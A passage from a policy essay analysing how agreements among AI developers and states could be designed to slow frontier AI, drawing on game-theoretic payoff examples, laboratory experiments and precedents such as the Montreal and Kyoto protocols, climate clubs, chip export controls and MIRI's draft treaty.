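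The other assumption is that the willing developers can agree on who joins. If ten are willing and the threshold is eight, each would prefer to be one of the two that stay out. Suppose they can't coordinate, and each joins with the same probability. Joining gains a developer 4.5 if exactly seven others join, but loses it 2.5 if eight or nine do. The expected gain and loss are equal when each joins with a probability of about 83 percent. The agreement then takes effect only about three times in four, even though none of the ten is determined to refuse. A unanimity rule avoids this problem because no willing developer can stay out and still benefit from the agreement.

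### What people do in the laboratory

In theory, parties that set their own threshold might still choose one below full participation. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) analyses a game in which countries agree on the minimum before deciding whether to join. It finds that the minimum can hold together a partial coalition, and offers this as an explanation for why such clauses are so common. In the ten-developer example, developers that did not know who would stay out would vote for the threshold with the highest expected total. That threshold is ten if nobody is sure to refuse, and eight if each refuses with 10 percent probability.

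Gerber and colleagues tested different thresholds on 196 students in Hamburg, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member of the group. Each member therefore earned 20 if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything. If three gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the three earned 24 each and the free rider earned 44.

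Before contributing, the students decided whether to join an agreement that forced its members to put in all 20 tokens. The experiment compared three rules for when the agreement took effect.

| Rule | Rounds with an agreement of four | Rounds with an agreement of three | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | – | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
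| All four must join; if that fails, at least three | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold produced somewhat fewer agreements than unanimity, though that difference could be due to chance. Contributions were clearly lower. Students were more willing to join when nobody could free ride on them. Under the rule of three, they were less likely to join if three members had joined in the previous round and another had free ridden on them.

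Group size explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the calculation that favoured eight out of ten. If the four students' decisions were independent, a success rate of 57 percent would mean that each joined about 87 percent of the time. Ten equally willing people would all join only about a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes that some companies refuse under any rule, whereas the students responded to the rule. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were special, with small groups, identical players and perfect enforcement.

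Other experiments suggest that people dislike carrying a free rider. In 2009, the economists Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let groups of four set up a body that punished members who did not contribute. There was no fixed threshold, yet when a group set up such a body, usually all four joined. In a later experiment, players voted on the threshold and then took turns deciding publicly whether to join. The clause worked very well when the best result required everyone, but when it required only some of the players, they often blocked agreements that would have made every member better off.

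Asking less of members may not solve this. In another experiment, coalitions that required smaller contributions attracted no additional members, although the theory predicted they would. Contributions rose substantially when each member proposed a minimum and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. Company boards may care less about fairness than students do, but they have a stronger reason to resent a free rider, because in a race it can use its savings to overtake them.

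### Bluff, extortion and delay

The threat to let an agreement lapse may not be believable. Suppose one of eight members leaves. The remaining seven would each get 3.5 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so they would gain by signing a new agreement with a threshold of seven. A member that expects this also expects to get 7 by leaving, compared with 4.5 by staying. Without a clause, the threat is believable only when there are four members, because the remaining three would stop anyway.

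The difficulty of replacing the agreement makes the threat believable at larger sizes. Suppose the agreement is meant to last five years. A member that leaves gets nothing until the other seven have signed a new one, and then 7 instead of 4.5 for the remaining time. It gains by leaving only if they sign within about 21 months. Governments that need parliaments to ratify a new treaty could easily take longer, but companies that signed a joint statement could sign another within weeks. The clause is therefore more likely to deter a departure in a treaty than in a voluntary pledge.

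A member could also stay for fear of setting off the chain of exits described earlier, but only if it expects the whole chain to happen quickly.

A pivotal party can also demand something in return for joining, as Russia did. Under a unanimity rule, each of the ten developers could threaten to stay out unless the other nine, who together stand to gain 58.5, gave it a share of that gain. If the threshold is eight and ten developers are willing to join, one of the two extra developers can replace a company that demands too much. Setting the threshold a little below the number of likely members therefore guards against extortion as well as refusal. Kyoto lacked this protection after the United States withdrew, because no other absent country with a large enough share of emissions was willing to replace Russia.

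Delay is probably the most serious objection to using these clauses for AI. Kyoto's second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020, but the amendment setting them needed 144 ratifications and did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. Many countries acted voluntarily while they waited. But American companies lead Chinese developers by three to seven months, so if they waited years for a threshold to be met, the situation would change completely in the meantime.

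A deadline with a fallback would limit the delay. An AI agreement could require every leading developer to join within 90 days and, if that failed, take effect with fewer members. The third rule in the Hamburg experiment worked this way, and contributions under it averaged 12.4, not reliably different from the 13.6 under strict unanimity. But a company could refuse in the first stage and hope that others go ahead without it in the second. In the experiment, groups that failed to reach unanimity were then less likely to form an agreement than groups that had needed only three members from the start. The failed attempt may have convinced students that somebody intended to free ride.

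The clause could also delay only slower development and other burdensome measures until participation reaches the threshold. The fixed floor of measures proposed earlier could apply from the day a company signs.

### What an AI clause should count

Setting the threshold as a number of companies is simple, and it can work if the companies are roughly equal. If six leading developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, a clause that required all six would take effect 53 percent of the time, and one that required at least five would take effect 89 percent of the time. But if the company that refused were the leader, the other five could not slow down without falling further behind it.

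The economist Hans-Peter Weikard and co-authors extended the theory of these clauses in 2009 to unequal countries, under different rules for sharing the gains. Inequality is the relevant case for AI because companies differ greatly. Suppose two developers each have 30 percent of the industry's computing power and eight others each have 5 percent. The eight small developers could meet a threshold of eight companies with only 40 percent of the computing power. A threshold of 80 percent of computing power would require both large developers to join, since the others would have only 70 percent if either stayed out.

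Computing power is also easier to check than most things about AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. But computing power has two weaknesses as a measure. Developers often rent chips from one another's parent companies or investors, so the clause must say whether rented chips count towards the owner's share or the user's. Also, as algorithms improve, the computing power needed for the same result falls by about a factor of three each year, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. A training run that needs 90,000 chips today might need only 10,000 in two years, so a holdout with a small share could become dangerous without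 buying more chips.

Capability is the most relevant measure for a coalition, because the coalition's lead over the fastest outsider limits how far it can slow down. A clause could require every company within three months of the most capable model to join. But which companies that included would depend heavily on the test and the date, as estimates of the lead do. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, Moonshot AI would have been within the three-month limit on 4 November 2026 and just outside it by 3 December.

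Combining the measures is probably the best solution. The clause could require participation by companies that together hold a large share of computing power, which is fairly easy to verify, and by every company that an agreed outside tester ranks near the front on a fixed date. The date should be recent. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols used figures from past years, which countries could no longer manipulate, but the AI industry changes so fast that even two-year-old figures might leave out a leading company.

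For a weakest-link risk, though, the clause has to cover every company capable of causing the disaster, however difficult that makes the agreement.

### Whether to name indispensable parties

Drafters can avoid disputes about measurement by naming the parties that must join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three, requiring ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature.

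The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 states it names, which had nuclear reactors or research programmes. Several, including the United States, China and India, never have ratified it, so the treaty is still not in force three decades later. Each named government can block the agreement, so a minimum-participation clause should name only parties without which the agreement would be pointless.

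For a treaty on AI, that probably means the United States and China. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post about another treaty proposal, also argues that the parties must include both. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a treaty that would take effect 60 days after any two states ratify it. This would be quick, but the two states might not have a leading AI developer. If they did, they might restrain it while every important rival remained free, so such a low threshold gives the first members almost no protection.

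### The missing clause in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues drafted fifteen articles that would prohibit the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and move most AI chips into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

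None of the fifteen articles specifies when the agreement takes effect, which is odd because several obligations depend on the date. For example, countries have 120 days from then to find their large groups of chips and move them into declared facilities, and the first review conference comes after three years.

The omission matters less than it seems if the United States and China both join, because the draft makes them indispensable in other ways. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto the work of the technical staff. A medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If the United States ratified with a dozen allies and China did not, an American laboratory would still need approval from Chinese inspectors for such a run. The notes to the draft say that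 no agreement is viable without both countries.

If a treaty does not specify when it takes effect, the usual rule of international law is that it does so once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. This default would work if only the United States and China had negotiated the treaty, but if thirty countries had taken part, any of them could block it. An article that required only the United States and China to agree before the treaty took effect would remove that danger.

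Requiring only these two also fits the purpose of the draft. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years, which would leave time to recruit other countries. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead gave council seats to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. That would share power more widely, but if the entry clause also required all five permanent members to join, Britain, France and Russia could each stop the agreement from taking effect, even though it mainly restrains other countries.

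MIRI also considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of AI chips join, and lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among those that control essential parts of the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, but Taiwan would find it hard to ratify a treaty alongside China because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material. A clause that required members to account for a high share of chip production would have to count that arrangement, or the coalition could never reach the threshold, even with Taiwan's full cooperation.

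With only two founding members, both would remain pivotal after the agreement took effect, since neither could sensibly continue a pause for long without the other. That gives each a strong reason to stay, but it also means that either could demand concessions at any time, because no third country could take its place. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving, during which it must give up its large groups of chips or make them unusable. If it complied, the other member could continue the pause without fear that the departing country would overtake it. But a country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up the chips it needed.

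## Penalties, payments and cheaper compliance

A participation clause deters a company from refusing to join only if the company would be worse off should the agreement lapse. A developer that expects to win the race may prefer that it lapse. To bring in such a holdout, the coalition has to make refusing less attractive or joining more attractive.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the ten-developer example, joining a working coalition lowers a developer's payoff by 2.5, the cost of 3.5 minus its own benefit of 1. A fixed penalty above 2.5 on every outsider therefore makes joining worthwhile however many others have joined. With a penalty of 2.6, all ten join, nobody pays the penalty, and the total payoff is 65. With a penalty of 2.4, the coalition stays at four and the six outsiders lose a total of 14.4. If nobody else gains what they lose, the total payoff falls from 26 to 11.6, so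 a penalty slightly too small is much worse than none.

A government can impose a fixed penalty. Competitors usually can't, because each controls only its own dealings. Their combined penalty therefore grows with the number of members. Suppose each member refuses to do business with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.6.

| Members so far | Penalty on an outsider | It gets by staying out | It gets by joining |
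|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

The tipping point is the number of members above which every remaining outsider prefers to join. Here it is four, which is the net cost of joining divided by the penalty per member (2.5/0.6, or about 4.2), rounded down. A coalition of four therefore stays at four, while a coalition of five attracts a sixth developer. Each new member raises the penalty on the remaining outsiders, so the coalition grows to ten. Heal and Kunreuther trace the idea of tipping to Thomas Schelling's 1971 analysis of how the racial make-up of neighbourhoods changes.

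A coalition of five is unstable because a member would get 1.6 by leaving but only 1.5 by staying. It becomes stable once a sixth member joins.

The four members could bring in the whole industry by paying a fifth developer slightly more than 0.1 to join, because the others would then follow without payment. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds a similar order in a different model, where rewards work best while few cooperate and penalties work best once cooperation has reached a certain level. The drawback of paying one developer is that each outsider may wait for an offer, hoping to be the one that gets paid.

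### How Montreal drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol began with 46 countries, including the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in 1997, and membership became universal in 2009. No country has used its exit clause, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

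The protocol bans trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The penalty for staying out worked like the one in the table. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until countries had little choice but to join.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that members never had to impose the threatened ban. Outsiders believed the threat because the ban would also benefit members by stopping production from moving abroad. The drafters had planned a further ban on products made using the chemicals, even if none remained in them. Experts judged this second ban unworkable, and the parties never adopted it.

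Poorer countries also got money and time. Since 1990, rich countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of complying, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to set up the fund. Developing countries also had ten more years to meet the limits. *Who will win the ozone game?* describes this grace period as a source of instability. A country could join, escape the trade ban and still use the chemicals for years. The paper also argues that poorer countries could have bargained for more money.

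Substitutes made compliance cheaper. The companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to make the new ones, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed the old one. Rabe (2026) writes that some large American firms were already securing patents on the next generation of chemicals and saw the mix of trade restrictions and subsidies as a way to sell them worldwide sooner.

### Which of Montreal's measures mattered

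The main producers may have needed no inducement. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of Barrett's 1995 report, cites a 1988 American government study which estimated that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion if other countries took part. If the United States complied alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, so on these figures it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

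In 1997, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' emissions cuts before the Montreal Protocol took effect rose almost in proportion to national income, as one would expect if each country had acted in its own interest. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that most of their emissions data were imputed (estimated to fill gaps) and that the data overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time were responding to the same data. That is a fair defence of their model of what governments thought they were doing, but it doesn't answer the objection that the actual cuts were smaller. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions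 with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

Even if the producers would have acted anyway, this doesn't explain why so many other countries joined. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that trade sanctions are the crucial feature that Montreal has and Kyoto lacks. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tests this theoretical argument by using the dates when countries ratified to estimate whether each ratification made the next one more or less attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, report Wagner's finding that, because of Montreal's trade restriction, early adoption by some countries led others to adopt.

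The fund's influence is harder to separate from that of the ban on imports from outsiders, which took legal effect in 1990, the year governments agreed on the fund. Evidence from other treaties suggests that money matters too. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of studies on why countries ratify environmental agreements, reports that treaties offering funds or technical help attract more members, while those with tighter obligations attract fewer. The largest study of treaty design it covers, of 200 agreements, found that stricter monitoring and enforcement did not deter countries from joining.

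*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) presents evidence that the Montreal Protocol spurred the development of substitutes, which many accounts say were ready before the negotiations. Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading candidates. Few mentioned them before 1987. Patents then rose by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent, compared with similar industrial chemicals that had no connection to ozone. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of 135 and 180 percent. Patents rose gradually over several years, whereas companies hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity and adapt them to refrigerators and air conditioners, which they did once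 they expected the old chemicals to become unusable.

Different measures therefore probably influenced different countries. The United States had its own reasons to act, the trade ban put pressure on countries that bought the chemicals or sold products containing them, and the fund mattered most to China and India, whose large home markets made them less dependent on trade.

### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed applying Montreal's approach to climate change through a "climate club". Members would set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff rate would not depend on a product's carbon content, because the tariff is meant to make staying out expensive.

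Nordhaus tested the club in a computer model of fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club held together. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100, many regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the carbon price. A tariff that secures modest restraint may therefore be far too weak to secure the restraint needed to slow an industry substantially.

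The model depends heavily on every country agreeing beforehand not to retaliate, an assumption Barrett and Dannenberg find hard to believe. In the ten-developer example, suppose each outsider retaliates, reducing each member's payoff by 0.6. A developer that joins now escapes the members' penalties but faces retaliation from the remaining outsiders. The tipping point rises from four to six, so a coalition needs seven members before the eighth wants to join. Starting a coalition of four would be foolish, because each member would lose 3.6 to retaliation, far more than the 0.5 it gains from cooperating.

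When outsiders can retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other parties. A party that thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining is therefore safer staying out, even if all of them would be better off inside.

Barrett and Dannenberg tried this with students at two German universities, who played 25 rounds in groups of five. Players chose whether to contribute to a public good, and the groups voted several times on whether to link trade to contributing. When the link was in place, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. One rule required only a single vote to create the link, while the other required as many votes as the tipping point and committed those who voted for the link to contribute.

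| Gains from trade | Votes needed | Groups that tried the link, out of 20 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 of 5 | 19 | 15 succeeded, 4 failed |
| High | 3 of 5 | 19 | Almost all succeeded |
| Low | 1 of 5 | 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Low | 4 of 5 | 15 | All succeeded |

Groups were slower to try the link when it required more votes, but they did better overall, especially when trade was worth less. A coalition should therefore combine penalties with a minimum-participation clause, so that the penalties start only when enough members have joined to push the rest to join. The Montreal Protocol combined the two in this way, according to Barrett and Dannenberg.

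World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are another obstacle because they generally forbid a member to treat one trading partner worse than another, with exceptions for health, natural resources and national security. A uniform tariff on all of a country's goods is difficult to fit into those exceptions. The rules also entitle the target to retaliate. In 2002, the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke WTO rules, and the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, chosen with the 2004 election in mind. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began.

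Barrett also argues that harsher punishments are often less believable because they also hurt those who impose them, and that countries expecting real penalties may water down the obligations to avoid ever facing them.

### The EU's border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the nearest thing to a climate club in operation, although it has a narrower purpose. European factories must buy permits for their emissions, and the mechanism charges importers a similar price to keep production from moving abroad. After a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, it has applied in full since 1 January 2026 to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027.

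The EU's carbon charge on imports is low for now because European producers still get some free permits and importers get a matching allowance. Both are due to end by 2034. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, which gives that country a reason to tax its own industry and keep the money. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, partly because its exporters would otherwise pay the EU.

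The charge depends on the emissions from making each product, unlike Nordhaus's tariff. That makes it easier to defend under trade law but harder to calculate, since making two identical steel beams can produce very different emissions. The charge also leaves most of the free riding in place. A country that exports little steel to Europe is barely affected, and one that exports more can send its cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere.

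Even this milder measure has met resistance. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025, and that August the EU promised the United States that it would work on "additional flexibilities". A large trading partner can apparently bargain for softer treatment, which is a problem if the largest holdout is also the most powerful.

### Paying a holdout to leave coal in the ground

A coalition with enough money can pay a holdout even without the leverage to penalize it. In *Buy coal!* (2012), Bård Harstad proposed that a climate coalition buy coal deposits in countries that refuse to join and leave them unused.

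Such a coalition otherwise faces leakage on two sides. Outsiders burn more coal when members burn less, and they mine more when members mine less because the price rises. Suppose coal sells for 50 a tonne, each tonne burned does the coalition 15 of harm, and an outsider owns two mines. In the first, mining a tonne costs 20, so the owner earns 30 and would want more to leave it in the ground than the coalition should be willing to pay. In the second, mining a tonne costs 48. The owner earns only 2 and would accept 5 a tonne to close the mine, which leaves the coalition 10 a tonne better off.

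The coalition should also buy deposits that are just too expensive to mine today, because outsiders would open them if the price rose. Once the coalition owns all the deposits near that margin, a small rise in price no longer leads outsiders to mine more, so the coalition can cut its own production without leakage. In Harstad's model this achieves the best possible result, even though the outsiders promise nothing and sell their deposits only because they profit.

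In practice, buyers can free ride on each other. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park untouched for about $3.6 billion. It gave up in 2013, having received roughly $13 million. Owners may also threaten to dig where they never intended to, so that buyers pay them not to.

Buying up chips would be a poor way to apply the idea to AI, because chipmakers can use the money to make more chips, whereas a closed mine stays closed. A better match for the unprofitable mine is an open-weight release that earns its developer little. If publishing a model with strong hacking abilities would bring in $20 million and do far more damage than that, the coalition could pay the developer to keep the weights private. Because this is a weakest-link risk, the coalition would have to pay every developer with a similar model, and the payments might encourage others to train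 one.

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that members pay into at the start and that returns more to those who cut their emissions more. This gives members a strong reason to stay and comply. The fund is less helpful with a determined holdout, because the holdout would have to pay in before getting anything back.

### What an AI coalition could withhold or offer

AI companies and governments have several counterparts to Montreal's ban and fund.

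| Measure | Who controls it | Whom it reaches | How a holdout escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips and cloud computing | The US and allied governments; chipmakers and cloud companies | Any developer that trains large models | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, buying Chinese chips |
| Government purchasing | Each government | Developers that sell to it | Selling to private customers or other governments |
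| Insurance | Insurers, and the courts and lawmakers that decide who is liable | Companies with a lot to lose in a lawsuit | Going uninsured |
| Market access | Lawmakers and regulators in large markets | Anyone who sells there | Staying out, or selling a separate version there |
| Shared safety tools | The developers and institutes that build them | Developers that find safety expensive | Using published tools without joining |
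| A share in AI's benefits | The leading developers and their governments | Rivals that expect to fall behind | Taking the share and racing in secret |

Restricting access to chips is by far the strongest measure. American and allied companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in making this case, but its claim is more credible because executives at leading Chinese labs also name the chip shortage as a main constraint.

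As they stand, however, the export controls give a Chinese company no reason to accept restraint, because doing so wouldn't lift them. A developer that loses 2.6 whether or not it joins still gives up 2.5 by joining. A penalty changes a holdout's decision only if it ends when the holdout joins. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The United States could have asked for outside safety testing as well as money, or instead of it. Such an offer would risk some of the lead that gives the coalition time to slow down, so it makes sense only if the resulting restraint is real and easy to check.

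China can also retaliate. After the United States extended its export rules to more Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need. Each side suspended its measures in November. Barrett and Dannenberg predict this pattern, and it suggests that a coalition should not assume it can threaten to withhold chips without harm to its own members.

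The US government could act alone against an American holdout, and cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to a developer without an auditor. If these companies agreed among themselves to do this, they might break competition law.

**Government purchasing** needs no new treaty and little new law. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Washington could limit such contracts to companies that have carried out the White House accord. But $200 million is small compared with what these companies earn from private customers, and the condition wouldn't affect DeepSeek. A government may also want less restraint and use its purchasing to penalize companies that keep limits. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their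 use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

**Insurance** could reward caution through lower premiums. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and the yearly chance of one is 5 percent at a careless developer and 1 percent at a careful one. Fair premiums would be $500 million and $100 million, so the careful company would save $400 million a year. But if a company has only $1 billion to lose before it goes bankrupt, it has no reason to insure the rest. The saving then falls to $40 million, and the public bears most of the risk. Insurance therefore works best for ordinary accidents at rich companies and worst for catastrophes. Insurers also lack the data to price such risks, and in late 2025 several asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from standard policies. If lawmakers required developers to carry a minimum level of cover, an insurer's refusal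 could become a real barrier to operating.

**Restricting market access** is the measure most like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and the EU already does it. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a powerful general-purpose model in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a simple way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

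A company that makes a tenth of its sales in the EU has less to fear from the fine than from losing the market. If restraint would reduce its sales by more than 3 percent, paying the fine might look cheaper, though the Commission can also order it to withdraw the model. The company can also release a cautious version in Europe and a less restricted one elsewhere, much as steelmakers can send their clean steel to Europe and sell the rest in other markets. A model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories may never reach the European market, although some of the worst accidents could start in those laboratories.

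**Shared safety tools** make restraint cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, publishes Inspect, free software for testing models. Holdouts can use it too, and a holdout that tests its models is safer than one that doesn't.

But lowering the cost of restraint doesn't automatically bring in more members. If shared tools cut the cost in the ten-developer example from 3.5 to 0.9, every developer would adopt the measure on its own, because each gains 1 from its own adoption. If they cut it only to 1.5, the stable coalition would shrink from four to two and the total would fall from 26 to 17. Adding the penalty of 0.6 per member solves this problem. Joining now sets a developer back by only 0.5 before penalties, so two members can induce the other eight to join, and the total rises to 85. Tools and penalties achieve much more together than separately, which may partly explain why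 the Montreal Protocol worked so well.

**A share in AI's benefits** is the counterpart of the Multilateral Fund. The closest precedent may be a treaty about fur seals. In 1911, Canada and Japan were killing seals at sea, which was wasteful and had brought the animals close to extinction, while Russia and the United States owned the breeding grounds. Canada and Japan, the holdouts, agreed to stop in return for a regular share of the harvest on land. Under a 1957 version, each of the two owners gave them 15 percent of its pelts. FAO counts the treaty as a success.

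AI companies could offer a slower rival a share of their profits or guaranteed access to the best models. This would reduce the enmity that drives the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, since a company that shares in the winner's success loses less by coming second. But nobody knows how much advanced AI will earn, and a rival that expects to win will want more than the leaders would offer. Access to the best models could also help the rival catch up by training its own models on their outputs.

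### Certification tied to trade

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a way to combine several of these measures. An international body would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries, not companies, according to whether their governments enforce those standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the chips needed to build AI. The proposal is modeled on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation safety. American regulators use its standards to decide whether a country's airlines may fly to the United States.

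Certifying countries gives each government a reason to deal with its own holdouts, because one careless developer could cause all of the country's exporters to lose their access. The penalty also ends as soon as the government meets the standard, whereas the chip controls have no such condition for ending.

The import ban would be difficult to apply to most goods. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Montreal's parties considered banning products made using the chemicals, but faced the same difficulty and dropped the idea. A ban on AI services and chips would be much more practical, and might be enough if it covered enough of the market.

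Critics of such schemes argue that they protect the companies that already lead. If certification costs $20 million regardless of a company's size, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it, and one with $50 million spends 40 percent. The leaders would also help write the standard and could require practices they already follow. The Chinese government would likely see a standard written in Washington and backed by chip controls as a plan to hold China down, whatever its purpose. Barrett makes the general point about climate sanctions, which may only provoke a trade war if countries consider the agreement unfair.

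The objection is serious, but the Montreal Protocol also helped incumbents, who supported it partly because they hoped to sell patented substitutes. That did less harm than it might in AI, because the protocol's fund helped latecomers buy the new chemicals. An AI scheme could limit its costly requirements to developers of the largest models, publish its tests, and certify any company or country that passes them. It could also pay for a small developer's first audit, which would cost the leaders very little compared with the business they stand to gain from the scheme.

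## Conditional commitments that add restraint when others join

A company can make a conditional commitment by itself, whereas penalties and payments need somebody with the power to impose them or the money to fund them. The company promises "I will do X if these others do Y", where X is more restraint than it would otherwise accept. An escape clause does the reverse, letting a company relax its restraint if others don't join.

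Conditional commitments and minimum-participation clauses both protect a company from restraining itself alone. A minimum-participation clause sets one threshold for all companies in a text they have negotiated together, while each company that makes a conditional commitment sets its own condition. One might require any four others to join, and another might require its two closest rivals. This avoids a long negotiation over a shared text, but the conditions may not be compatible, and somebody has to work out whether they are.

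### How to work out who acts

Suppose six companies each state the smallest number of participants, counting themselves, at which they will slow down. Their answers are 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and "never". The outcome is the largest group whose members' conditions are all met. We can find it by starting with all six, removing every company whose condition fails, and repeating until every remaining company's condition is met. Here the company that said "never" drops out and five remain. None of them requires more than five participants, so all five slow down.

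Now suppose one of the companies that asked for five asks for six instead.

| Companies left | Their minimums | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, never | The one that said never |
| 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | The one that asked for six |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | The one that asked for five |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4 | The one that asked for four |
| 2 | 3, 3 | Both |

No company slows down, because one of them required five participants instead of four. This resembles the chain of exits described earlier, but no company has acted yet, so the problem is still easy to fix. If that company accepted four, four companies would slow down.

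The calculation gives the best outcome the promises allow, but companies may not reach it on their own. If each waits to see two others move first, nobody moves, even though five of the conditions could be met together. Somebody therefore has to collect the promises and announce the result, so that everyone starts on the same day. The wording also matters, because two companies that each promise to slow down "once the other has slowed down" will both wait forever. Promising to slow down "if the other commits to slow down from 1 March" can work.

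Companies can also make their commitments conditional on specific rivals. If A commits to act when B does, B when C does, and C when A does, all three act together. If C also requires D to act, and D refuses, none of them acts. Naming rivals suits AI better than counting them, because a coalition can slow down only as far as its lead over the fastest outsider allows, which depends on who joins. But any named company can cancel the commitment by refusing to act.

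### Assurance contracts

In an assurance contract, people pledge money or effort that they owe only if enough others pledge too. Many crowdfunding websites work this way. Like a minimum-participation clause, the contract can still fail simply because people expect it to.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises a small payment to everyone who signs if the contract fails. Suppose a sponsor offers the ten identical developers a contract that requires all ten to restrain themselves, and promises each signatory 0.2 if anyone refuses. If the other nine sign, a developer gets 6.5 by signing and 0 by refusing. If fewer sign, it gets 0.2 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the others do, and the sponsor pays nothing if all ten sign.

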